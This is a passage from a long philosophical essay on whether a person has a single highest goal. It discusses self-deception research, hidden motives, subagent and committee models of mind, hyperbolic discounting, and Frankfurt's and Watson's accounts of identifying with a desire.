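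If the unconscious part always had its way, the person's actions would bear no relation to his words. Other people would soon stop trusting him, and his conscious mind would eventually notice too. So, in Alexander's account, the unconscious part pays for some good behaviour. He imagines a man who wants to impress a woman who cares about rainforests, and who could give money to the World Wildlife Fund. Suppose that her belief in his concern is worth $B$ to him, that a donation raises the probability of her believing in it by $\Delta p$, and that the donation costs $c$. He should give when

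$$\Delta p \times B > c$$

If her belief is worth 500 dollars to him and a donation would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.6, he should donate up to 50 dollars. So he would donate 20 dollars, but nothing if the charity refused donations under 1,000 dollars.

The man also has to keep up his own belief that he cares about rainforests, so he may give a little even when nobody he wants to impress is watching. Alexander explains in the same way why he once crossed the street to avoid a beggar. This seemed odd to him afterwards, since either he wanted beggars to have his money or he didn't. By crossing before the beggar could ask, he kept both his money and his belief that he was compassionate. One of his readers offered the simpler explanation that people dislike awkward encounters. Alexander also concedes that his account does not predict when the conscious mind will openly criticise the unconscious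 one, as when a nervous flyer says that she knows the plane is safe.

Other readers questioned whether concealment explains much about consciousness. One thought evolution could have produced better liars more easily than a separate, deceived conscious mind. Tim Tyler argued that consciousness mainly selects what needs attention. For example, a person absorbed in a book stops noticing background noise, which has nothing to do with impressing anyone. Trivers's hypothesis could still be true despite both objections, because it requires only that people deceive themselves about some things, and consciousness may have evolved for other reasons.

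Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the hypothesis directly in two experiments with a total of 688 participants, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). The participants first did a cognitively demanding task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done well. Before any meetings, all participants privately estimated their own performance. Those who expected to try to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest.

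To test whether confidence helps people persuade, the experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback on their performance. Those who became more confident by luck were more persuasive in the meetings that followed. As Trivers's hypothesis predicts, the prospect of persuading others raised people's confidence, and higher confidence made them more convincing. The estimates were private, so they are hard to dismiss as boasting.

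Two later studies had similar results. In *Strategically Delusional* (2020), Solda and colleagues found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own test performance and favoured good news when they could choose what information to look at. Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi (2022) studied international debating competitions, whose organisers assign speakers to sides at random. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side, and so did their confidence in its case. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

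These experiments concern beliefs about test scores and debating motions, and their results can be explained without hidden goals. The participants knew they wanted the money, and the debaters knew they wanted to win. A debater who spends her preparation time looking for arguments on one side may come to believe that side because those are the arguments she has found. The studies also do not show that participants kept an accurate estimate in their minds while believing a flattering one. They support the claim that useful false beliefs can arise without deliberate lying, which Dai's model depends on, but they do not test whether people have unconscious final goals.

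### School and medicine

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler apply this reasoning to large institutions. They argue that people go to school, visit doctors and give to charity partly for reasons they do not acknowledge. They usually start with the motive people give for an activity, look for details that this motive explains badly, and propose another that explains them better.

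Employers pay a large premium to people who complete the final year of a degree, although students probably do not learn far more in that year than in earlier ones. Simler and Hanson conclude that much of the value of schooling lies in showing employers that a student is clever, hard-working and willing to conform, even though students say they go to school to learn.

This motive need not be hidden, however. The student who revises to pass an exam so that she can become a nurse knows that she wants the qualification. If she told her grandmother that she was studying out of love for physiology, she might be leaving out a motive she could easily have named. The pay of graduates cannot show that a motive is unconscious. To show that, Simler and Hanson need evidence that people fail to recognise the motive when they have no reason to disguise it.

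Medicine is a better case, because few patients would say they see a doctor to show that someone cares. Simler and Hanson rely partly on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s and early 1980s. Families with free care used considerably more of it than families who had to pay part of the cost, yet on average they were hardly any healthier, although poorer people with high blood pressure did benefit. If extra care does little for health, its popularity needs another explanation. Simler and Hanson suggest that people provide and accept it as a sign of concern, much as a neighbour brings food to someone who is ill.

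But a patient who overestimates what doctors can do would also use too much care, even if health were all she wanted. Simler and Hanson reply that patients rarely look up which doctors and hospitals get the best results, as they presumably would if health were their only concern. That is some evidence for a second motive, although patients may not look because they trust their own doctor or find the information too hard to use.

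In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss what a person can do with such an explanation. Hanson says that when he is ill, he reminds himself that medicine is mostly a way for people to show that they care. He then worries less about whether he sees a doctor today or tomorrow, though he still goes. He thinks the book has probably changed most readers' behaviour very little. His case suggests that someone can learn about her own hidden motive from studies of other people without ever coming to feel it.

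### Small, middle-sized and large choices

Hanson has since argued that people's conscious motives explain some of their choices much better than others. In *Choice At Different Abstraction Levels*, he divides choices by size, from a driver's small adjustments to the steering wheel on the way to work, to the choice of route, to the decision about where to work.

He thinks conscious goals best explain middle-sized choices. People say they went to the shop because they needed groceries and drove because it was too hot to walk, and these explanations are mostly right. They understand their smallest choices less well. Body language, for example, often reflects concerns about status that people would deny. Conscious goals also explain the largest choices less well, such as where to live or whom to marry. In a later addition, he says conscious goals explain work, sport and travel better than behaviour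 that people call "cultural".

Hanson's preferred explanation for why people understand their large choices poorly is cultural evolution, the process by which some habits spread through a population and others die out. On this account, people copy the large-scale habits of those around them, whether or not the habits fit together, and then make up reasons for them, but they work out consciously how to carry them out. A woman might marry at about the age her friends do, explain unconvincingly why she married then, and explain very well why she chose a particular hall for the wedding. Another possible explanation is that each person makes too few large choices to understand them well, but Hanson replies that people could learn from the vast numbers of others in their society who make similar choices.

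*Why Focus On Mid-Level Goals?* adds a reason why conscious attention settled on the middle of the hierarchy. Hanson illustrates the hierarchy with a traveller whose plan includes a flight, which requires boarding the plane, which requires sitting in the right row. Communities enforce norms by talking about who did what. Talking takes time, so people cannot discuss each movement of a hand as it happens. The highest goals are hard to observe and describe, so it is hard to accuse anyone of having the wrong ones. People can most easily praise, blame and defend actions between these extremes, such as failing to turn up as promised. Hanson proposes that conscious minds developed to keep a defensible account of such actions ready. He notes that large businesses and armies are exceptions, since they often state and measure their highest goals and hold their leaders responsible for them.

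If Hanson is right, the woman with the soup should trust her answers less as she goes up her hierarchy. She is probably right that she lifted the pan to pour the soup and went out to deliver it. She is more likely to be wrong about why she cares about being a good friend, which is where a search for a highest goal has to end. But Hanson supports this pattern with everyday examples, not measurements. Some of the contrast may also come from the questions he asks, because explaining why you married someone means summarizing several years, which leaves more room for error than explaining a trip to the shop with "I needed groceries."

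His explanation also fits poorly with Dai's model, in which an unconscious part of the mind, with its own goals, drives the largest choices. If people instead copy those choices from their neighbours, a chain of reasons may end in a habit that serves none of their goals, conscious or unconscious. Hanson thinks such habits may still be useful because they have survived a long process of selection. He therefore worries about the modern ideal of sincerity, which encourages people to reshape their habits around simple motives such as true love or true patriotism. Their large choices would then make more sense to them, but they might lose any benefits of the old habits.

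### Whether the unconscious part has goals at all

The main objection to the second position is that natural selection can produce useful behaviour without putting its purpose anywhere in the brain. A taste for sugar could spread because it led our ancestors to eat fruit, even though no part of them wanted calories. One reader told Dai that the master in his story was evolution and the slave was the brain. Dai answered that by the master he meant the unconscious parts of a person's own mind. That is a much stronger claim, and evidence that a behaviour once helped people survive or reproduce does not establish it.

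Hanson often has the weaker claim in mind. In Minds Almost Meeting he says that his book with Simler is about "distal" motives, the evolutionary or cultural pressures that shaped a behaviour, rather than the "proximate" plan in someone's head. Callard objects that this teaches her nothing about her own desires. Being told that her sexual desires evolved so that she would have children doesn't help her understand them, because what she seems to want is so different. Hanson replies that evolutionary psychologists can account for many details of desire, such as whom people find attractive and when.

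Both could be right. An evolutionary account might predict the details of a desire even if no part of the person has the goal it mentions. As Callard points out, many people want sex but not children. They use contraception for years without apparent resistance from any part of themselves. If an unconscious part of them were planning for children, we would expect it to interfere.

Dai's four goals avoid this difficulty, since they don't include having children. One reader remarked that Isaac Newton never reproduced, which counts against the idea that evolution itself was directing him, but Newton did gain a great deal of status. It is still unclear whether anything in Newton was aiming at status. The reader who took the master to be evolution suggested that people tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, such as hunting whales or digging. The same reader noted that pain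 doesn't stop when it becomes useless. Torture wouldn't hurt if an unconscious planner could switch pain off whenever that served its goals.

Dai asked what, in that case, changes people's interests in a way that seems purposeful. The explanation might simply be that praise feels good and people gradually become absorbed in activities that feel good. The number theorist would then lose interest in mathematics as the praise faded and become fascinated by politics once people applauded his speeches. No part of his mind would need to represent status as a goal or work out how to get it.

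To tell a planner from such a mechanism, we would need cases in which praise does not bring status. Suppose an academic gets daily compliments from strangers online for remarks that make the colleagues who decide on his promotion respect him less. An unconscious planner that wanted status should make the compliments less enjoyable, whereas the simple mechanism would keep him posting. One of Dai's readers wrote that he had stopped enjoying computer games when his master "realized" that they brought him no real status. Another replied that somebody should tell his own master the same about the website they were both writing on. These anecdotes prove little, but the second is what we would expect if the mechanism responds to approval and does not plan ahead.

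Michael Vassar, commenting on Alexander's essay, suggested that some unconscious systems pursue goals as animals do, while others only produce fixed responses. A craving for a cigarette is hard to classify. If the tobacconist is shut, the smoker will find a petrol station, which looks like the pursuit of a goal, but he may be using his conscious intelligence to find it.

Dai acknowledges that real people are much more complicated than his model, in which he assumes that the unconscious part's goals are stable and consistent. Without that assumption, the woman with the soup might still be wrong about why she values friendship. She could value it because she likes approval, copied her parents' habits and fears being alone, without having noticed any of these influences. But the influences may not serve a shared aim, in which case her goals would have hidden causes but she would have no hidden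 highest goal. One reader described human beings as slaves with no master, which is close to the view that evolution left people with many values and no ranking among them.

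## The case that a mind has several goals and no highest one

On the third position, people have many final goals and nothing in the mind stands above them. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) gives an evolutionary argument for this. Natural selection preserves genes according to how many copies they leave, but it did not produce people who care only about leaving copies. Yudkowsky writes that creatures who did would eat because they believed food helped them reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets got in the way. They would see no point in sex with contraception. Grandmothers would look after the children until they used more of the family's resources than they contributed, and would then kill themselves.

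He thinks such creatures are possible in principle. They wouldn't need hunger, since they would know that animals which starve leave no young. But natural selection cannot redesign a brain from scratch, and animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but it doesn't have to if fat tastes good. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already found rewarding. People now enjoy chocolate, recordings of Bach and sex with contraception, whether or not these lead to children.

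On this account, people's drives have a common cause but no common aim. The reward itself need not be that aim, because it can train an animal to want apples without becoming the thing the animal wants. Most people, as Dai noted, would refuse to have their brains wired for constant pleasure. But the argument concerns where people's goals start, so it doesn't rule out that an adult has since arranged her goals under a single one, such as a religious vocation.

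A woman may look inward and find that she loves her children, likes sugar and has no wish to spread her genes. If Yudkowsky is right, she is not mistaken about what she wants. Biologists can explain why she has these wants from the history of her species, which she could not have discovered by introspection.

### Minds made of parts

Several writers have tried to explain how a mind with many goals and no highest one could still act sensibly. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is itself a mind. His main example is a child playing with blocks. A process called Builder makes towers using simpler processes that find, grasp and place a block. Another, Wrecker, knocks towers down. Both belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep for control of the child.

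Minsky suggests that these conflicts can end without a judge, because the longer the processes within Play remain in conflict, the weaker Play becomes against its rivals. If the child can't choose between building and wrecking, she ends up going to eat. One part of a mind can also exploit another. Minsky describes growing sleepy over a problem and then imagining that a rival professor was about to solve it. His anger kept him awake, even though the problem didn't interest the rival. He says Work can't simply switch Sleep off because an animal that could do so would risk wearing itself out.

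Minsky explains self-observation by imagining one part of the brain, B, whose inputs come from another part, A, rather than from the outside world. B might detect that A keeps repeating itself, and interrupt it, without understanding what A is working on. B can therefore detect patterns in A's activity but may not detect A's goals. Minsky also thought that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Yudkowsky similarly observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people rarely lose track of their own plans but often become confused when they start talking about goals in the abstract.

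The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person by time instead. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that people and animals discount future rewards along a hyperbola. If a reward of size $A$ is $D$ days away, and $k$ measures the person's impatience, its present value is roughly

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

Suppose that for a man with $k = 1$, staying up on Tuesday to watch television is worth 60 on Tuesday night, and feeling rested is worth 100 on Wednesday. On Sunday, he values the television at 60/3 = 20 and the rest at 100/4 = 25, so he plans an early night. On Tuesday, the television is worth 60 and the rest only 100/2 = 50, so he stays up. His preference reverses as the temptation gets close because his discounting is hyperbolic. If the value of a reward instead halved with each day of delay, he would prefer television on both days.

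The man on Sunday and the man on Tuesday therefore have different aims, and neither has authority over the other. Ainslie thinks they can still bargain. If the man believes that staying up tonight will lead him to stay up on the next three nights, he has to compare two series of rewards. Staying up all four nights is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 to him, and going to bed each night is worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so he goes to bed. On this view, willpower is a personal rule that lasts only as long as each successive self expects the later ones to keep it.

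Here the self making tonight's choice looks at past conduct to predict future conduct. This resembles self-inference, except that the prediction affects what it predicts, because a man who expects to break his rule tomorrow has less reason to keep it now. He also has a motive to misdescribe his lapses. If he decides that Tuesday didn't count because he had a cold, he can watch television and still believe he has kept the rule.

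Kaj Sotala's *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of essays he began in 2019, combines global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, with Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. According to the theory, many specialised processes compete to place information in a shared workspace, and people are conscious of whatever gets in. The therapy treats a patient's mind as a set of parts, some of which protect the patient from painful memories. Sotala calls such parts "subagents", meaning parts of a mind with their own goals. A man whose classmates laughed at him might have a subagent that keeps him quiet in meetings.

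In Sotala's account, one subsystem can monitor what the other subagents put into the workspace, but it can't inspect those subagents directly. Often a person doesn't notice that a thought came from one of them. The quiet man may think that the meeting isn't worth contributing to and take this for a fact about the meeting. Sotala thinks that, with practice, the man could recognise this thought as the output of a part that expects people to laugh. However, much of the evidence for particular subagents comes from therapy and meditation, and a patient told to look for parts may describe his feelings as parts for that reason alone.

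### A committee that cannot be led in circles

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, showed in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a mind can have many goals without a complete ranking among them and still be safe from exploitation through a series of trades. An animal with McCulloch's circular preferences could be exploited this way. It would pay a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A, and would end up with what it had at the start, minus three pennies.

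John Wentworth's example is a committee that must agree unanimously before it swaps one pizza for another. *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 sequel he wrote with David Lorell, gives figures for such a committee, with the two of them as its members. Three of their toppings are enough to show how it works. We can treat John and David as two subagents in one mind.

| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
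|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

The committee accepts a trade only if both members gain. It will trade mushroom for pepperoni, since each gains 1. It won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because John would lose 1, or anchovy for mushroom, because David would lose 2. It also won't trade anchovy for pepperoni, because David would lose 1, or pepperoni for anchovy, because John would lose 2. So the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but it has no preference between anchovy and either of the others and keeps whichever of the two it has.

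The committee's preferences are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If it were indifferent between anchovy and mushroom, and between anchovy and pepperoni, all three would have equal utility. That contradicts its one preference, which is between mushroom and pepperoni. So no utility function represents the committee's preferences.

Yet nobody can lead the committee round in a circle. Suppose that a series of accepted trades took it from one pizza through several others and back to the first. Every trade raises David's utility, so we would have

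$$U_D(x_0) < U_D(x_1) < \dots < U_D(x_n) = U_D(x_0)$$

and the first pizza would be worth more to David than itself. No such series exists.

Wentworth also points out the converse, that whenever preferences over a finite set of options contain no circle, some committee of this kind would produce them. He takes this as theoretical support for the idea that people contain negotiating subagents, especially since people's preferences often depend on how they reached their present situation. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Someone with these preferences could not say which city she prefers without taking her route into account.

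The converse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a committee can describe someone who has no subagents, just as a utility function can describe someone who has no highest goal. A person may lack a preference between two careers because she knows too little about them, or because they are too hard to compare. The rule also leaves some choices open. If the committee has no pizza and someone offers it a choice of mushroom or anchovy, its preferences don't determine which it takes.

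Readers of *Why Subagents?* doubted that a real mind needs unanimity, since people often act while part of them objects. One suggested that a decision needs agreement only from the subagents strong enough to block it. The model also has no part that looks at the whole. David could correctly report that he likes anchovy best, and John that he likes pepperoni best. But if either spoke for the committee, he would attribute to it a ranking that it doesn't have.

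### Why the parts might agree on a ranking

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee could stay as it is, after an argument from Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the argument. David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't move from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, because each vetoes one of the steps. They could sign a contract beforehand in which John promises not to veto the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David the move from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

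Suppose that David and John have mushroom on 50 evenings and are offered anchovy, and have anchovy on another 50 and are offered pepperoni. Without the contract, they refuse every offer, and David's utilities add up to 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200 and John's to 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. With the contract, they eat anchovy on 50 evenings and pepperoni on 50, which raises David's total to 250 and John's to 200.

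The plain contract fails if the offers are lopsided. If there are 20 evenings of the mushroom kind and 80 of the anchovy kind, David's total falls from 260 to 220, so he would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide who gives up a veto. If David gives up his with probability 1/4, the two can expect 80 evenings of anchovy, as before, and 20 of pepperoni in place of mushroom. This raises David's expected total from 260 to 280 and John's from 120 to 140. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the whole system behaves as if it were maximising one utility function.

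They acknowledge several weak points in their argument. David and John consider only the present offer when they trade, but think about all future offers when they sign. The two must also agree on which offers are likely. If John expected mostly mushroom evenings and David expected mostly anchovy evenings, each would expect to give up more than he gained, and there might be no probabilities that suited them both.

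In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one rule for acting on incomplete preferences, in which an agent vetoes any trade that looks worse to one of its parts at the time. An agent could instead look ahead. If it has mushroom and can see that trading for anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it can accept both trades. It gets the benefit of the contract and still has no preference between mushroom and anchovy when those are the only two on offer. An agent that can't look ahead won't know that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change. Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural selection might act as such a designer, which leaves the human case open.

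Another difficulty is enforcing a bargain between parts of a mind. One reader imagined two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one. Both would do better to toss a coin than to drown, but the loser would have every reason to fight for the seat. Some life choices are similar. A woman who could become a nun or raise a family cannot alternate between them, so the part of her that loses can't expect a turn later. No court enforces agreements between parts of a mind. Ainslie's personal rules may be the nearest thing to a contract between them, and people often break those rules.

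Even if the contract held, David would still want anchovy and John would still want pepperoni. They would have agreed on how to choose, but neither would have adopted a new goal that both of their old ones served. Wentworth and Lorell's argument, if it works, shows that a mind with many parts tends towards a single ordering of its options, but not that it tends towards a highest goal.

### Keeping up an identity

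Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, doubts that utility functions are the right way to describe goals. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes that a goal is a representation of how someone wants the world to be, much as a belief is a representation of how it is. He admits the idea is still rough, partly because he isn't sure what a representation of the world consists of.

He compares the two using the example of a great cathedral. A utility function scores every possible state of the world, which is easiest when the score depends on something simple, such as how much of each good people consume. An architect with a cathedral in mind knows in detail how its parts should fit together, but she might have no idea how to score a cathedral that differs from hers in forty ways, or which gamble between two inferior cathedrals she would accept. She works by noticing where the building falls short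 of her ideal and correcting it, as a rocket corrects its course towards a target.

This works best when she is already close. A schoolboy who wants to run a large company can't steer towards it in small corrections, and first has to choose between plans. Ngo says people make such choices to maintain an identity, such as "I'm a good person" or "people love me", choosing goals and plans that fit it and avoiding evidence that might show it to be false. He suggests that maintaining an identity may be the outermost process in a person, with the others running inside it.

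This resembles Carver and Scheier's hierarchy, with self-image at the top. But an outermost process isn't necessarily a highest goal. The self-image of the woman with the soup may explain why she chose to help, but her goal is for her friend to get better. Her identities may also conflict, as they did on the night of her son's concert. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that difficulty with a lower goal can make people reconsider a higher one. Someone who wants to see his family and finds every flight to Chicago full may decide to invite them to visit him instead.

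Another reader asked where identities come from. The answer in the discussion was that people adopt identities that fit the ones they already have, and that the earliest grew out of whatever their brains happened to reward. Once established, an identity can survive a great deal of punishment, and some people keep theirs even under torture. If that is right, asking why a person has an identity leads back through their history to what their brain happened to reward, which explains how they got the identity but doesn't justify it.

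If Ngo's proposal is right, then when the woman asks herself what she wants most, her answer may come from the process that maintains her picture of herself. "I want to be good to the people I love" could still be true, but it would be suspect, because a person with that picture would need to believe it.

### One planner or many

Ngo also objects to the division between instrumental and final goals. He compares a person's values to genes. Plants rarely lose the genes for chlorophyll because so many later genes depend on them, not because the rest of the plant exists to pass those genes on. Similarly, he thinks, children begin with a few values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become values themselves, and people call their oldest values final. Critics answered that many people never grow to love their jobs, even after years of doing them for the money, and that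 people can love an activity the first time they try it. Someone who eats spinach for her health would stop if she learned that it was useless, but her liking for chocolate doesn't depend on such a belief.

A reply to Ngo in February 2026 suggested asking instead how closely one part of a mind manages another. Suppose a part that wants caffeine starts a second process to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken. Tea would now serve the wider aim better, so the coffee process must give way. If it had complete freedom, it might keep pushing the person to go out to a café. Minds have therefore developed ways to limit such processes. They can confine one to a narrow task, hide some options from it, or shut it down. The more closely a goal is managed, the more instrumental it looks, and a goal that isn't managed at all looks final. A strict hierarchy would need a single unmanaged part at the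 top, but the proposal doesn't require there to be only one.

When a mind manages a process by restricting it, a restriction that keeps the process away from one bad idea usually keeps it away from several good ones too. Management also affects self-knowledge. If the part of the mind that looks inward is also managed, it may be unable to consider some possibilities, and it won't necessarily notice that they are missing. The mind may have supplied some of what that part takes for plain observation.

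Critics in the same discussion denied that brains contain many planners. One said that his mind seems to have a single place for the current goal, which different goals occupy in turn while the others monitor for anything that would damage them too badly. Another, who had worked in computational neuroscience for about two decades, agreed. He argued that planning relies heavily on the global workspace, which can handle only one plan at a time, though he acknowledged that the evidence is indirect. On his view, goals compete for attention all the time, but none produces plans against the others unless it has use of the whole brain's planning ability.

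His example is someone writing a comment on a website. She has learned to expect criticism for blunt comments and praise for clever ones, so as she imagines different replies, she feels like closing the page at one moment and rewording a sentence at the next. Her two learned expectations are enough to explain this, without supposing that there are two agents in her.

A defender of parallel parts replied by describing his own bedtime. One part of him wants to sleep because he is tired, another wants to sleep because tomorrow has to go well, and a third wants to stay up because sleeping will bring tomorrow sooner. Another critic mentioned someone who was trying to save money and felt an urge to buy a pizza quickly, before he could notice what it cost. A scheming part could produce that urge, but so could a habit, if hurried purchases had escaped his attention before. Showing that a mind has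 many planners would require finding a plan with several new steps that a person carried out without ever attending to its aim.

The two sides agree that a person has no permanent highest goal, but they expect different errors when she looks for one. If she contains many planners, the one that answers may be wrong about the others. If she has one planner whose goal keeps changing, she may report her present goal correctly but wrongly think it also guided her yesterday. Asking "what do I want most?" might even create a new goal, such as giving a respectable answer.

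### Whether an urge is a goal

Scott Alexander raised a more radical doubt in a series of essays on the online forum LessWrong in 2011. He imagines a robot that turns its camera from side to side and fires a laser at anything blue. The robot has a rule about when to fire and no goal concerning blue things, though onlookers conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. If someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, the robot fires uselessly at the image and never attacks the projector.

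Alexander thinks people attribute goals so readily because doing so makes behaviour easier to predict. A player of the computer game Civilization IV can't work through the program that controls her opponent, but if she assumes it wants to win, she can predict that it will attack an undefended city. She also predicts other people's behaviour by assuming they have goals. Alexander suggests that people attribute goals to themselves too, and are then puzzled when they fail to do what their supposed goals require.

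Alexander uses imaginary buttons to distinguish preferences from mere tendencies. A dieter who sees a biscuit feels an urge to eat it. If there were no biscuit, he would feel no urge to press a button that transferred one from a shop to his stomach, and he would gladly press a button that removed his urge to eat biscuits. Alexander calls this urge a tendency. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, and would refuse to press a button that took away the wish. Alexander calls this wish a preference. He therefore rejects the idea of negotiating with the unconscious mind. He compares such negotiation to offering a tornado some empty villages to destroy if it will leave the towns alone.

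The test is less decisive than it seems, because the dieter's conscious mind presses the button. If he contained a subagent that wanted biscuits, his conscious mind might still be glad to be rid of it, just as David might be glad to remove John from the committee. A smoker with a craving is a harder case for Alexander, because he would press the button to end the craving, yet he goes on to a petrol station when the tobacconist is shut. His behaviour adapts to new circumstances in a way that the robot's does not. One reader added that the test can give different results for the same desire. Someone may resent her urge to browse a website the night before a job interview and welcome it the night after.

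Alexander extends his doubt to the conscious mind. He thinks it understands what a preference is and acts on its own preferences to a small degree. But many people who sincerely believe that helping others is the most important thing give away much less than half their income. If his doubt were taken far enough, introspection would often have no goal to find. A person would watch her own behaviour and supply a purpose that makes sense of it, as the onlookers did with the robot.

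One reader objected that this argument would count against beliefs as much as goals, since attributing beliefs to people also makes them easier to predict. Yet Alexander himself had a goal, which was to find out the truth about the robot. Another reader questioned his low opinion of the unconscious mind. People who work out a moral principle often find a case in which following it seems appalling, and then they revise the principle. Their reaction comes from processes they can't observe, but they treat it as better evidence of their values than the principle they consciously adopted.

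## The case that people settle their values by reflecting

Someone who drops a moral principle because one of its consequences appals her may be finding out what she valued all along, or deciding something that had been open until then. Defenders of the fourth position think the latter is common. If they are right, the question "what do I want most?" can lack a complete answer until a person thinks about it, and her thinking helps determine the answer.

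### Siding with a desire

The woman who wishes she didn't enjoy gossip has what Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), calls a second-order desire. To explain what makes a desire someone's own, Frankfurt relies on a stronger kind of second-order desire, which he calls a second-order volition. This is the wish that a certain desire should be the one that moves you to act. Not every second-order desire is that strong. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving, so that he can understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. He might even lock it away beforehand.

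Frankfurt imagines three men with the same irresistible addiction. The first hates it and wants his desire to abstain to win. By siding with that desire he makes it "more truly his own", and he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. The second may also have some desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term he also applies to animals and very young children, though this man may reason cleverly about how to get the drug. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded, so the craving is his own even though he couldn't have resisted it.

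On this account, we find out what Caplan's drinker really wants by asking which of his desires he sides with, not which is stronger or which is conscious. If he wants his wish to stop drinking to prevail, that wish is his own, however often he drinks anyway.

A person can side with a desire without much thought, since some people who want to be kind are simply moved by kindness. Siding with a desire also doesn't guarantee self-knowledge, because people can deceive themselves about both their first-order and second-order desires. But Frankfurt also describes people whose second-order desires conflict. Until such a person resolves the conflict, she has no preference about which of her desires should move her, so if she asked which one was really hers, there would be no answer yet to discover.

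### Why the higher desire should count

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asks what gives a second-order volition its authority, since it is itself a desire and so only adds another competing desire to the conflict. The woman might wish to lose her taste for gossip merely because she dreads her mother-in-law's disapproval. She might also not care whether that wish wins, which would make her a wanton about her second-order desires. If she needs a third-order desire to back the second-order one, the third will need backing too.

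Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He says that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has left no further question open. Watson replies that if this means only that the man refuses to go on asking, he has stopped at an arbitrary point. If the commitment is what settles the question, then the order of the desire doesn't matter, and he could have committed himself directly to working.

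Watson separates wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any value in doing so. Upbringing can produce similar wants. Someone may shrink from divorce because she grew up thinking it wicked, although she no longer sees any reason to stay married. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles she would say make up a good and defensible life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He says that people usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win, and that they often come to value a course of action they had never wanted before.

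A person can question any of her values, but only from the standpoint of other values she still holds. Watson therefore thinks nobody can step back from all her values at once. He adds that she may have more than one standpoint and be unable to resolve the conflicts between them. So even thorough self-examination might not lead to a single highest value.

Watson's definition depends heavily on what a person judges to be good in a cool moment. He admits that a strong desire can temporarily affect this judgment, and that it is something of a fiction to say that most people have a worked-out plan of life. A woman might put friendship first on one calm evening and achievement first on another. Watson could say that her values conflict, or that she hasn't finished forming them, but we can't tell which from his definition.

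### Frankfurt's later answers

Frankfurt returns to the regress in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988), where he compares commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the result, then check the check, and so on without end. But she has good reason to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Likewise, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further inquiry would change her mind. If she was torn between two desires, her decision makes one of them part of what she wants and the other something she has to contend with.

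This makes the stopping point less arbitrary, but the comparison fails because a column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it. If the woman's decision helps to determine what she values, there may be no independent answer for her to be right about. A fanatic, or someone who has never heard a good objection, can also be free of reservations. Frankfurt accepted some of this. In a passage quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he says that the expectations behind a wholehearted commitment may be wrong, but that this makes the commitment risky, not impossible or unjustified.

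The same book raises a difficulty with having a single highest goal while also being committed to particular things. A utilitarian thinks that everything else matters only as far as it maximises utility, so he would have to keep reminding himself that his attachment to a friend was conditional on its doing so. It is hard to see how he could form the attachment. If a wholehearted commitment has to be unconditional, a person with several of them has not made them all subordinate to one goal.

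Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which is roughly the absence of any inclination to change one's condition. As Peeters argues in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, both answers stop the regress, but identification is too strong a test of being a person and satisfaction too weak. A woman torn between a convent and a family, for example, doesn't identify wholeheartedly with either desire, yet she is surely a person. An exhausted man may have no inclination to change anything and still feel that his life isn't his own.

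Even so, Frankfurt (2005) holds that people can't commit themselves to just anything, because reason and love strictly limit people as well as decisively motivating them. A mother who considers whether to care about her son may find that she can't decide against it. On this view, reflection settles some questions about what a person values, but it starts from attachments they didn't choose.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

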